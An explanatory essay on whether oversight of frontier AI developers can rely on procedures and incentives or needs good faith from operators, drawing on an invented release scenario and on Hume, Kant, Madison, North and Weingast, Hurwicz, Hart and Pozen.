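# Procedures and good faith in the oversight of frontier AI developers

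## What is the disagreement about procedures and good faith?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art. Governments, researchers and the developers themselves have written many rules about which dangers to test for, who checks the tests and who may approve a release. Some of the people who carry out these rules stand to make a great deal of money from a particular result. The disagreement is about whether the rules can still work if those people are selfish or dishonest, or whether they need honest people at certain points. Political thinkers have argued over the general question for centuries, and frontier AI is a new and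 rather awkward case.

Oversight of a developer covers training, internal use and release, as well as the products on sale. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and practice problems through a model and adjusts it until it performs well. In internal use, the company's staff use the model for work such as writing code, sometimes before any customer sees it. At release, the developer decides whether to make the model available, to whom and with what safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal use, release, information security and how the company makes its safety decisions, since a model can do harm without ever reaching the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly proposed that regulation apply to companies above a certain size, measured for example by yearly spending on research or computing, and that it often focus more on their procedures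 and activities than on the features of any one model. This kind of oversight depends heavily on what people inside the company choose to write down and hand over.

The operators of an oversight procedure are the people who run it: company leaders and staff, auditors (outside assessors who examine the company's claims) and public officials.

Developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do, and the technology changes faster than the rules. Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives both points as the usual argument for having private bodies do inspections instead of government agencies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the point about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In four years, he writes, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Some mistakes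 may also be irreversible, because a developer cannot call back a model that thieves have copied.

### Good faith, trust and incentives

A procedure is a rule, fixed in advance, that states who must do what, on what evidence, and what happens if they do not. "Companies should test their models carefully" is not yet a procedure because it leaves these details open.

Good faith is honest effort to serve the purpose of a rule, even where no one would catch a failure to do so. Suppose a tester has finished every test on the required list, and then finds that a question nobody thought to include gets a dangerous answer from the model. If she reports it, even though no one would know if she didn't, she acts in good faith. Virtue is more demanding because it is a settled trait of character, such as honesty or restraint, that holds when nobody is checking. The tester might report her finding because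 she likes her colleagues or is proud of this project, and behave differently in her next job. So an institution that needs good faith from its operators does not necessarily need virtuous ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust as an attitude that one person has towards another, and trustworthiness as a property of the person trusted. Usually A trusts B to do something in particular, which B must be competent and willing to do. Philosophers mostly agree that trust involves relying on someone plus some further element, but they disagree about what that element is. For Annette Baier it is an expectation of goodwill, which is why we can feel betrayed by people we trusted but only disappointed by an alarm clock that fails to ring. On this view, past some point, the more A monitors and constrains B, the less A is trusting B.

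Russell Hardin's account of trustworthiness is closer to the regulator's situation. He held that a person is trustworthy if she wants the relationship to continue and therefore counts the other side's interests among her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone can keep a relationship going while ignoring whatever the other side never finds out about. The objection also applies to AI. A developer that wants a long and comfortable relationship with its regulator has a reason to look after the things the regulator can see, but much less reason to look after the rest.

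Relying on a developer's incentives means expecting good conduct because bad conduct would leave it worse off, through fines, lost customers or scandal. That expectation is sound only if bad conduct really would leave it worse off. Trusting the developer means expecting good conduct even where bad conduct would benefit it. Oversight is trust-based when it rests on the developer's own word, with no outside check or penalty. In a verification regime, outsiders can check the developer's claims without having to believe the developer. Most real schemes mix the two. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law as a mixture in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims.

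### An invented release

A country might require developers to test, before releasing a new model, whether it gives "substantial help" to someone planning a cyberattack on the electricity grid. An outside auditor would have to report on the tests, and the company's board of directors could approve the release only if the report showed no substantial help. A regulator could fine a developer that broke the rule.

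Now suppose the model does give substantial help, a rival will release something similar next month, and everyone at the company wants to release first. The company can act in bad faith at four points.

A developer can act in bad faith when it produces the evidence. Its staff can give the model too little time in the tests, ask it clumsy questions, or test an earlier and weaker version. They can also repeat a test until it comes out well and submit the last result. Hardly any of this requires a false statement. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights an admission on this point from an essay Amodei published in September 2026. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

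An auditor can check the evidence by reading the file without rerunning any of the tests, perhaps because the developer pays for the audit and could hire someone else next year. Even a diligent auditor may see only what the developer lets it see. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers today have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information, and that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. The strictest of their four proposed levels of audit would rule out serious deception by the company, but they do not think it is feasible yet.

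Someone then has to decide what the rule means by "substantial" help. Suppose the tests show that the model can write a working attack in an hour, and that a skilled engineer would have needed a week. A board that wants to release the model will find an interpretation of "substantial" that excludes this, and the minutes of its meeting may contain nothing untrue.

Finally, officials may abandon enforcement because a lawsuit would take years, because the government wants its national champion to win, or because an official hopes to work for the company. GovAI's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* supports supervising these firms only if the aim matters more than the risks of giving public servants discretion.

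In a made-up example, an early release earns the developer $500 million. The auditor notices a rigged test half the time, and the regulator imposes a fine in two out of five of those cases, so the chance of a fine is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If the fine is $1 billion, cheating costs $200 million on average, and a developer that cares only about money will cheat. The fine has to exceed $2.5 billion before cheating stops being profitable. In general, cheating is profitable whenever the gain is larger than the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size.

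A legislator could raise the fine, but the 0.5 and the 0.4 depend on how hard the auditor looks and how hard the officials push. The developer's incentive to be honest therefore depends partly on the conduct of other people, who have incentives of their own. A fine also comes after the release, so it can't undo the harm if the harm is irreversible.

The United States has an arrangement that resembles the invented rule without its last step. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audit reports and enforce repairs. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, so each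 company's own directors have the final say. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed in early December to hire the outside auditor by the end of the month and will aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Older law still applies to the signatories, and Baker Botts notes that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices.

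### Three positions

*AI Governance at the Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests sorting governance proposals by their assumptions about who should have oversight, who gets which tasks, and whether the mechanisms would achieve their purpose. A further assumption is that the people given those tasks want the mechanisms to work, and people who write about AI governance disagree about how far proposals can rely on it.

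Evidence of good faith is hard to interpret because honesty and self-interest usually lead to the same behavior. A developer that tests carefully may have conscientious staff, or it may fear that a disaster would ruin it, and outsiders can't tell which from the tests. The most informative cases are those in which honesty requires a large sacrifice and cheating would probably go unnoticed, but these cases also leave the least evidence. A failure of oversight is not in itself a sign of bad faith either, because an honest auditor who lacks the skill to spot a rigged test will pass it as readily as a corrupt one.

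One position holds that well-made procedures work even among knaves, David Hume's word for people who pursue only private interest. Hume and James Madison gave this view its classic form. It leads to a design principle called the knave assumption, which is that institutions should be built to work even if everyone in them is a knave. In the invented release, a designer who followed this principle would rely on incentives rather than look for an honest auditor. She would pay the auditor from a public fund, reward a second auditor for whatever the first one missed, offer staff money for reporting rigged tests, and set the fine well above $2.5 billion. With luck, the rule becomes self-enforcing, meaning that each party has its own reasons to keep it.

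Brundage leans partly this way in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, where he asks for federal fines on violators together with incentives to report mistakes honestly. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay with much less authority, states the position more purely. It argues that every current framework "assumes good faith by the specifier", meaning whoever decides what values an AI system should have, and calls for "mechanisms that remove the need for trust". One candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that could let a company prove that its model has some property without revealing the model. The essay estimates that this is three to five years away for AI governance. It also calls for "leadership that genuinely thinks for everyone", which seems to rely on good faith again.

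The best support for this position would be cases where a procedure stopped or exposed operators who had the motive and means to cheat, and everyone involved did only what their own interest required. The position would be weaker if companies followed good rules to the letter while defeating their purpose, or if the known exposures turned out to depend on insiders who spoke up against their own interest.

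A more moderate view is that procedures work only if some operators act in good faith. People who hold it can accept all the designer's measures above but doubt that they go far enough, because no list of tests covers every danger, someone has to interpret words like "substantial", and the chain of people checking other people has to end somewhere. The view is easy to hold in an untestable form, because proponents of the view can blame any failure on a lack of good faith and credit any success to good faith that no one observed. A testable version would specify which operators must act in good faith and at what point in the process. For example, it might claim that a rule fails unless the staff who produce the evidence are honest, whatever the board is like. Cases where the same procedure gave different results when run by different people with similar incentives would support such a claim.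 A procedure that worked even though the named operators were plainly self-interested would count against it.

The remaining position is that character decides the outcome and procedures add little. Donald Trump came close to it in September 2026, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reports that this was the third time in three days he had pushed back against calls for regulation. He does not fully hold the position, because he also claimed "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over the companies, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*, and that power consists of procedures.

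Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats developers' character as important but not the only factor. He thinks the size of the danger is largely up to developers and the societies that govern what they make, and that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The disagreement is almost entirely about whether to rely on developers' willingness to do this or to require it. Amodei does not want to rely on willingness alone. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* summarises his proposals as calling for a slower pace that others can verify and that does not depend on individual companies choosing restraint.

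People who worry that AI companies get too much benefit of the doubt raise two objections to relying on character. The LessWrong post *fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* grants that the individuals at these companies are mostly known to be well-meaning and competent, but complains that observers therefore keep treating the companies as good-faith actors. That inference is shaky, because a firm's incentives can lead it to do things that none of its decent employees would have chosen. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that even the careful, responsible practice Amodei hopes to spread through the industry is "still woefully inadequate" for what the companies are trying to build. If he is right, a developer with excellent people and sincere intentions could still release something disastrous.

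The character view would gain support if some developers kept expensive promises that nobody could enforce, while others evaded strict rules whenever they liked. It would be hard to defend if the same leaders behaved differently once a rule or a competitor changed how much they stood to lose by being honest.

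## Why did liberal constitution-makers plan for rulers of bad character?

Liberal political thinkers want to limit what a government can do to the people who live under it. Those writing in the eighteenth century planned for bad rulers because every country gets one sooner or later, and a limit that works only under good rulers fails when people need it.

### Hume's knaves

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, an essay of 1741, defended the knave assumption as a maxim for anyone who designs a constitution. He thought the maxim was "false in fact" and found it strange that politics should need it. His argument for keeping it goes roughly like this:

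1. If only the goodwill of our rulers protects our liberty and property, then nothing protects them.
2. People behave worse in groups. Fear of disgrace keeps an individual fairly honest, but a party member can count on his own side to approve of whatever helps the party, and he soon learns to ignore the other side.
3. An assembly decides by majority. Once self-interest moves most of the members, the assembly acts as if it had no honest members at all.
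4. A designer should therefore ask what each part of the government would do if it followed its own interest, and approve the design only if the division of power makes that interest agree with the public's.

Suppose that five of a company's nine directors hold shares that will rise sharply if a new model comes out this month. They can approve the release even if the other four are completely honest. But five honest directors can also outvote four greedy ones, so Hume's argument depends on self-interest moving the majority. He asserts that it always will, but gives no evidence. A cautious designer might adopt his maxim anyway, much as an engineer plans for a load that a bridge will rarely carry. That reasoning assumes the precaution is harmless, and the economist Bruno Frey later objected that rules written for knaves can weaken the good faith of everyone else.

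Hume's maxim is that constitution-makers should suppose every man a knave, but the constitution in his own example survives partly with the help of honest men. The House of Commons controlled the money, so it could have stripped the king of his powers one at a time. Hume explained that it did not because the king could hand out jobs and honours, which gave many members a private interest in leaving the Crown alone. These members were not a majority by themselves, but he wrote that the Crown carried the House when "assisted by the honest and disinterested part" of it.

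### Kant's devils

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided that they had reason. He was replying to the many contemporaries who thought that only angels could keep a republic going. Kant reasoned that each devil needs general laws to survive among the others, but would secretly exempt himself from those laws if he could. No devil wants his neighbours to be exempt, however, so their selfish aims conflict. He concluded that a well-organised state can use this conflict to make the devils behave in public as if they had no bad intentions, without making any of them better.

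Kant's condition that the devils have reason means that they must want to survive, foresee the penalty for cheating and fear it more than they value the gain. This excludes a devil who would burn down the town to spite his neighbour, and also one who is wrong about the consequences. A developer that sincerely believes its dangerous model is harmless has the second problem, whatever its motives. Kant also argued only that a solution must exist, and left the design to others. A design for devils who cheat in secret would need some way to detect the cheating.

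Kant had an answer to people who would rather look for a good ruler. Titus and Marcus Aurelius were about as good as Roman emperors got, but their successors, Domitian and Commodus, were dreadful. Kant concluded that having a good ruler doesn't show that the form of government is good. He argued that a good constitution would have kept both successors out, because their unfitness was known early and the ruler had enough power to exclude them. Marcus Aurelius instead left the empire to his own son, Commodus. Two successions are a small sample, but they show a weakness in relying on character, since good leaders eventually leave and may choose their successors badly.

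### Madison's rivals

James Madison, in *The Federalist 51*, came closer to a blueprint. The essay appeared in a New York newspaper in February 1788, in defence of the proposed American constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written it. Hamilton certainly knew the maxim about knaves, which he quoted from Hume.) The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Boundaries on paper do not keep the branches of government apart.
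2. Officials in one branch will resist another only if they have the legal power to do so and a personal motive for using it.
3. They will have that motive if their own standing depends on the powers of their office, and if the other branches have little say in their appointment or their pay.
4. A constitution that arranges offices in this way can therefore make ambitious people restrain one another.

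Madison's premises explain why many checks fail. An official who can block a decision has a strong motive not to if their salary depends on the person making it. An unpaid critic with no vote may have plenty of motive to resist but no power. The auditor in the invented release has some power but little motive to use it, because the developer pays for the audit.

Madison allowed exceptions to his principle. Judges need rare qualifications, so he would let other branches appoint them and rely on permanent tenure to end their sense of dependence. He thought the legislature would inevitably be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it into two houses elected in different ways. Nor did he think it was enough to give an official a power, since he worried that a president with an absolute veto might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.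 He called such checks "auxiliary precautions", with dependence on the people as the main control, and elsewhere he wrote that self-government needs some virtue in the people.

He saw two further protections in a large federal country. The states and the national government would watch each other, and society would contain so many competing interests that a majority could seldom unite to oppress anyone. The second protection works only if the interests differ. Ten AI companies that all want weaker testing rules are a single interest on that question.

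### Why would a ruler keep the bargain?

A king might accept a limit on his power when he needs help, then ignore the limit once he has the help. Modern economists and political scientists argue that a constitution has to be self-enforcing, meaning that it must still be in the king's interest to keep it afterward. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast apply this idea to rulers who borrow money.

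Reputation gives even a selfish king some reason to repay his lenders, because he will struggle to borrow again if he cheats them. Suppose he owes £100,000, and being able to borrow in future is worth £20,000 a year to him, starting next year. If he values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, that future borrowing is worth £20,000 × *d* / (1 − *d*) to him today. If *d* is 0.9, it is worth £180,000, which is more than he owes, so he repays. But suppose an enemy army lands, he is no longer sure of being king next year, and *d* falls to 0.7. Future borrowing is then worth only about £47,000 to him, so he keeps the lenders' money.

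These numbers are invented, but North and Weingast point to a long history of rulers who broke their agreements under the strain of major wars. Concern for reputation restrains rulers least when they are fighting for survival, so North and Weingast see institutions as a supplement that binds rulers when reputation alone would fail. An AI company that expects the next six months to decide whether it wins or disappears is in much the same position as those rulers.

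### England before and after 1688

In seventeenth-century England, the early Stuart kings usually spent more than they collected and made up some of the difference with "forced loans", which they obtained by threats. In 1617 James I raised just under £100,000 for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest, refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown repaid it in 1628.

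The lenders could do little about it. The king could issue proclamations without Parliament, and a royal court called the Star Chamber could reverse judgments against the Crown. He could also dismiss judges who ruled against him, as happened to Chief Justice Coke. In 1624 Parliament passed a statute against selling monopolies over existing trades. The rule was sound, but the king had no reason to obey it, and the Crown evaded it for as long as it could find money elsewhere.

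Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, but the Crown still had a motive to abuse its power. In 1672 it partly repudiated a debt of more than £1 million. In the 1680s it rewrote town charters so that its opponents could not win seats in Parliament. James II then turned on his own supporters, who joined the opposition to remove him in the Glorious Revolution of 1688.

After the revolution, the king could not raise new taxes or change loan terms without Parliament's consent, and Parliament gained the right to audit his spending. He could no longer dismiss judges at his pleasure. North and Weingast give two reasons why it was in William III's interest to keep this bargain. The English had dethroned two kings in forty years, so the threat of removal was believable. In return for its larger role, Parliament also voted him enough tax revenue for the major war he badly wanted to fight against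 France.

North and Weingast think Parliament's motives were no loftier than the king's, so they have to explain why it did not start robbing people itself. Part of their answer is that Parliament could approve spending only for purposes the Crown had proposed, while independent courts limited what the two could do together. The lenders also gained protection when they formed the Bank of England in 1694. Government loans now went through the Bank, which would have had to stop payment if the government stopped paying interest. A government that cheated on its old loans would therefore have found it hard to use the new ones.

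The main evidence for this account comes from government borrowing. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Such a sudden increase in borrowing would normally raise interest rates, but the rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s. Lenders must have come to think the government a safer borrower, though this took some time, since they were charging 14 per cent five years after the revolution.

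This evidence still comes from only one country and one revolution. North and Weingast accept that underlying economic conditions helped the debt to grow, though they doubt that these conditions can explain how suddenly it grew. They also list the political ideas of the time among the causes, so the case cannot show that self-interest alone explains the outcome. They think the opposition to the early Stuarts would probably have failed if the Crown had had a standing army. The later bargain held because Parliament and its allies could credibly threaten the king, an ability that did not come from any written clause.

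### How a public rule helps people resist

Nobody wants to be the only rebel, which weakens the threat to remove a ruler. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, each of whom has to guess what the others will do.

A simple example, with invented payoffs, has a ruler and two citizens, A and B. If the ruler respects the limits on his power, each citizen gets 8 and he gets 4. If he breaks them, he tries to take 3 from each citizen. A and B then decide simultaneously whether to resist. Resisting lowers a citizen's payoff by 1 and succeeds only if both resist, in which case the ruler falls and gets 0.

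| After a breach | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A 7, B 7, ruler 0 | A 4, B 5, ruler 10 |
| **A gives in** | A 5, B 4, ruler 10 | A 5, B 5, ruler 10 |

If A expects B to resist, A should resist too, because that raises A's payoff from 5 to 7. If A expects B to give in, resisting alone would reduce A's payoff from 5 to 4. Resisting together and giving in together are both stable outcomes, so the citizens can remain stuck giving in even though both hate the ruler. With these numbers, A will resist if the chance of B joining in is above one third. The ruler will respect the limits if he thinks the chance of joint resistance is above 60 per cent, since a breach would then give him less on average than the 4 he gets by respecting them.

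A public rule can change these expectations without changing the payoffs. Suppose the ruler introduces a new harbour fee. A may think it an outrage, but she can't be sure that B agrees. If a well-known rule forbids any tax without Parliament's consent, both can see that the ruler has broken it, and each knows that the other can see it, so they both know when to act. North and Weingast read the settlement of 1689 partly in this way, as a statement of when the king would face removal.

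A clever ruler will avoid uniting his victims. He could take 3 from A alone and give 1 of it to B, who would then have 9. If B joined A's resistance, he would have only 7, so he doesn't join, however clear the rule is. B has a selfish reason to help A only if he expects to be the next victim, as James II's supporters eventually were.

In *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2014), Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui tested this kind of game in the laboratory. A leader chose whether to take from two subordinates, who then decided simultaneously whether to challenge him. Playing the game repeatedly was "far from sufficient" to deter the leader, and communication between the subordinates was critical. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui replaced every individual with a group and found the same rates of exploitation and resistance. This makes the results mildly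 more relevant to boards and agencies, which are groups, although a laboratory game is very different from a conflict with a government or a large company.

In the American election of 1800, people in B's position did turn on their own side. Econlib quotes Weingast's account, in which enough Federalist voters came to see their party's use of its powers as illegitimate, and they helped vote out President John Adams. The model can explain this if those voters feared that a future government would use the same powers on them. But they may just have thought it was wrong, and the vote is consistent with either motive.

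### What has to be in place

These writers' plans could work without good rulers, but only if power was divided, breaches were visible, and someone was able and willing to react. England's lenders had all three protections after 1688. A lender knew on the day interest was due whether the government had paid, and Parliament could refuse the king's next request for money.

Oversight of AI developers meets these conditions less easily. Nobody outside the company goes unpaid when a tester rigs a test, and a regulator may react too late to undo the harm. Power inside a company may not be divided at all. The political economist Andrew Hall makes this complaint about Anthropic in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026).

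A self-enforcing agreement also protects only the people who can enforce it. Parliament represented wealth holders, and the bargain of 1688 made their wealth safer. People with no money to lend and no seat in Parliament had nothing to withhold, so they could not enforce the bargain. Similarly, a government and a developer that both profit from early releases could honour a lax testing rule for years because it serves their interests, while other people bear the risk.

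## Why might constitutional procedures still need virtue?

James Madison thought constitutional government needed virtue as well as rival ambitions. Within two weeks of publishing his essay on how ambitious officials restrain one another, he published two more that relied partly on better motives than ambition. In June 1788 he told Virginia's convention on ratifying the Constitution that no form of government could protect a people without any virtue.

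Later writers found further reasons to think that procedures need some virtue. Somebody has to watch the people who enforce the rules. Officials may have to treat the rules as binding, not just fear the penalties. People can obey a rule to the letter while defeating its purpose, and a free state can't force its citizens to have the habits it relies on. These arguments differ in how much virtue they require and from whom.

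### Madison's voters

The House of Representatives would start with 65 members, and critics worried that so few men could easily betray the country. In *Federalist, no. 55*, Madison gave some answers that relied on incentives. For instance, the state legislatures would be watching, and members could not take any federal job that the government had created or made better paid during their term. He also pointed to the Congress that had run the War of Independence, which never betrayed the people even though it was smaller, met in secret, and had not been elected by the people at large. This is weaker evidence of virtue than he thought, because its members had rebelled against a king and could expect little mercy if they lost.

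James Madison concluded that people have enough depravity to justify some distrust, but also enough good qualities to justify some confidence. Republican government, he wrote, "presupposes the existence of these qualities in a higher degree than any other form".

In *The Federalist 57*, Madison argued that a constitution should first find rulers with the most wisdom and virtue, then take precautions to keep them virtuous. He gave five reasons to expect loyalty from a member of the House. Voters will usually have chosen him for his good qualities, and he will feel some gratitude for their support. His vanity will attach him to a system that honours him. He will soon face another election, and he and his friends will have to live under any law he passes. Madison thought the constitution would help stop the House from exempting itself from its own laws, but he relied "above all" on the vigilant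 spirit of the American people.

At the Virginia convention, Madison said he thought Congress would do its duty about as readily as it would neglect it, and he complained that his opponents assumed it would do every mischief it could. He believed voters would have enough "virtue and intelligence" to choose good representatives, though he denied placing unlimited confidence in the representatives themselves.

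This fits *The Federalist 51* quite well, since Madison meant rival interests to back up the voters and make up for "the defect of better motives". Voters are supposed to choose decent officials, and ambition restrains the bad ones they elect. The scheme can therefore survive many dishonest officials, but it needs better people among the voters. *The Federalist's Heart of Darkness*, a Law & Liberty commentary on *The Federalist 55*, reads Madison as requiring stronger and more widespread virtue than other forms of government do.

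A defender of self-enforcing rules could reply that even selfish voters would throw out a House that exempted itself from taxes, since everyone else would have to pay more. That seems right, so Madison's voters don't need virtue in such cases. They do need it when a majority could profit by robbing a minority, which Madison expected to be rare in a large country but still possible.

Selfish voters also have little reason to find out whom they are voting for. If a bad representative would cost a voter $1,000, and her vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the election, then studying the candidates is worth about one cent to her. Voters who study them anyway must have some other motive, which may simply be that they enjoy politics. Madison's argument therefore depends on a great many people having a little public spirit, and on any majority that has the chance to be unjust having more of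 it.

### Who guards the guardians?

The Roman poet Juvenal mocked husbands who set guards over their wives, because nobody could trust the guards either. A second set of guards would need a third to watch them, and so on without end. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He had won the prize for work on designing rules for people who act in their own interest.

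Hurwicz argued that a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only his own strategy, may still need enforcement. Some game theorists conclude that it doesn't, but they have usually counted only the moves that the rules allow. In a sealed-bid auction, every bidder may have made her best legal bid, and one of them might still do better by paying the clerk to open her rivals' envelopes. Hurwicz said that we should study the "true game", which includes the illegal moves, and that enforcement succeeds when those moves are less attractive than the legal ones. A designer who checks only the legal moves therefore has not shown that a rule is self-enforcing. North and Weingast's account of England avoids this mistake because they counted the king's illegal options.

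Hurwicz then gave several ways to stop the regress. A few rules need no guards. For example, spikes in the road can slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Elected supervisors answer to voters, who suffer from bad enforcement and can remove the people responsible. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, with the first guard watching the last.

Hurwicz assumed that watching a guard makes him truthful, but guards who watch one another in a circle could agree to share the treasure instead. If three guards split 300 gold coins, each gets 100, so a selfish guard will report the plot only for a reward of more than 100. Someone outside the circle has to care enough about the treasure's safety to pay that reward, so the guards' honesty depends on that person's motives.

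Hurwicz also described an agency where staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials set up a sting and had the culprits arrested. Hurwicz thought it reasonable to believe that these officials acted from self-interest, since the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame. He did not identify the agency, so readers can't judge whether he was right about their motives. Even if he was, catching bribe-takers helps an official's career only if voters, or whoever decides promotions, dislike bribery.

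Hurwicz's other answer relied on character. He called people "intervenors" if their ethical standards rule out corruption and they have enough power, money or standing to correct those below them. He thought such people existed, though they were perhaps rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them.

A few intervenors might be enough. If one supervisor in ten is an intervenor, a chain of five supervisors has about a 41 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a chain of ten has about a 65 per cent chance. These figures assume that appointments are independent of each other, which they probably won't be in a corrupt agency, because the people who share the bribes also decide whom to promote.

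The regress does not prove that every system needs virtue. Hurwicz held that rewards and punishments can sometimes produce honest enforcement without intervenors. Where incentives favor dishonesty, the argument supports placing a few honest people in posts high enough to expose the rest, and appointing them through a process the corrupt can't control.

### Officials who accept the rules

Fear of punishment has another limit, because punishment depends on officials. Someone has to find that a person broke the law, and someone else has to collect the fine or jail the person. These officials need a shared way to tell what the law is.

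In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set two conditions for a legal system to exist. People in general must obey the law, whatever their motive. Officials must also accept, as common standards for their own work, the rules that settle what counts as law, how to change it and who decides disputes. Accepting a rule in this sense means using it as a guide and criticising oneself and one's colleagues for departing from it. A judge who follows the rules only because he fears dismissal has no reason to follow them once dismissal becomes unlikely.

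Hart asked what would happen if each judge treated the rules for recognising law as binding only on himself, and never criticised a colleague who ignored them. Different courts could then recognise different laws, and nobody would have grounds to call any of them mistaken. He thought the system would lose the unity and continuity that make it a legal system.

Hart's argument does not quite show that procedures need virtue, because he allowed that officials might accept the rules out of long-term self-interest, habit or a wish to do as others do. A defender of self-enforcing rules can therefore agree with him and explain acceptance as coordination. On this view, a bailiff obeys the judge because the police, the clerks and the other bailiffs obey her too, and refusing would only get him dismissed.

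Coordination gives officials less guidance when they can't tell what their colleagues will do. *Bad Faith Constitutionalism* (Whittington, 2023) cites Slobodan Milosevic's refusal to concede defeat in the Yugoslav election of 2000 as a clear constitutional crisis. A selfish police officer in such a crisis wants to end up on the winning side, so he waits to see who is winning. If everyone waits, the incumbent has the advantage. Many officers stood aside when crowds took over the parliament in Belgrade that October, perhaps on principle, or perhaps because they could see by then how large the crowds were.

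The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that officials will restrain themselves even in calmer times. He argues that an official with a sound policy that happens to be unconstitutional is unlikely to give it up voluntarily, which is one reason to let courts have the last word. His proposal reduces the number of people who must accept limits on their own plans, but not to judges alone, because other officials still have to carry out rulings against themselves. *Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism, and the Rule of Law in a Populist Age* argues that the United States has never had pure judicial supremacy and probably never could.

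Hart's argument therefore requires most judges and senior officials to accept the rules, but it still holds if some only pretend to. Self-interest can often lead them to accept the rules. But even sincere acceptance guarantees only that the law works as law. Hart warned that a society in which only officials accepted the rules might be sheeplike, and that the sheep might end up in the slaughterhouse.

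### Keeping the letter and defeating the purpose

Officials can accept every written rule and still use the rules in ways that ruin them. In *Constitutional Bad Faith*, the law professor David Pozen (2016) distinguishes subjective bad faith, which centres on dishonesty or disloyalty, from objective bad faith, which is unfair or unreasonable conduct whatever the person's state of mind. American contract law counts evading the spirit of a bargain as objective bad faith. A supplier who never lies may still act in objective bad faith by doing exactly what the contract requires at the most damaging moment it allows.

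Pozen gives a political example, Mitch McConnell, who as Senate minority leader declared in 2010 that his party's most important goal was to make Barack Obama a one-term president. McConnell was candid about this, and he may have believed that defeating Obama would serve the constitution. Pozen interprets Obama's complaint about Republican obstruction as saying that it violated a principle of fair dealing on which the system depends. Obama faced a similar charge when he claimed that American forces in Libya were not engaged in "hostilities" within the meaning of a law restricting the president's use of force. Senators objected that this defeated what Congress had intended.

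Courts rarely punish bad faith by one branch of government toward another. Pozen suggests several reasons. Judges struggle to define bad faith or to establish the motives of a whole legislature, and the politicians they accuse can retaliate. Judges also have their own powers to protect, so they may not want to encourage accusations that others could make against them.

Madison's theory gives another reason, which is also the argument that constitutional procedures enforce themselves. If ambition is meant to counteract ambition, then a president who stretches his powers is doing what the designers expected, and Congress should stretch its own in response. Pozen notes that courts look for bad faith much more readily in police officers and prosecutors, whose victims have no comparable way to retaliate. But he also reports two criticisms of the theory. Nothing in it ensures that the contest between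 branches ends well for the public, and politicians may fight for their party instead of their branch, so Congress may not resist the president when one party controls both.

Mark Tushnet (2004), in *Constitutional Hardball*, describes the most serious conflicts of this sort. In constitutional hardball, politicians act in ways that are legally defensible, though sometimes only barely, but that break the settled understandings behind the constitution. Control of the whole national government is at stake. Tushnet observes that these understandings are hard to identify outside a crisis because they "go without saying". In 2016, for instance, the Republican majority in the Senate refused to consider Merrick Garland, Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court, which Pozen (2018) calls vigorous hardball. The constitution gives the Senate the power to withhold its consent and sets no deadline for a vote.

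Hardball can turn out well. Tushnet treats the events around *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the Supreme Court claimed the power to strike down federal laws, as an early example. Anyone who values that power has to admit that breaking an unwritten understanding can sometimes lead to a better one.

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that democracies need two unwritten norms to restrain political competition. Mutual toleration means accepting one's opponents as legitimate rivals. Forbearance means not using a legal power to the full when doing so would plainly violate the spirit of the law. They compare forbearance to restraint in a casual basketball game, where players avoid bad fouls so that the others will be willing to play again tomorrow.

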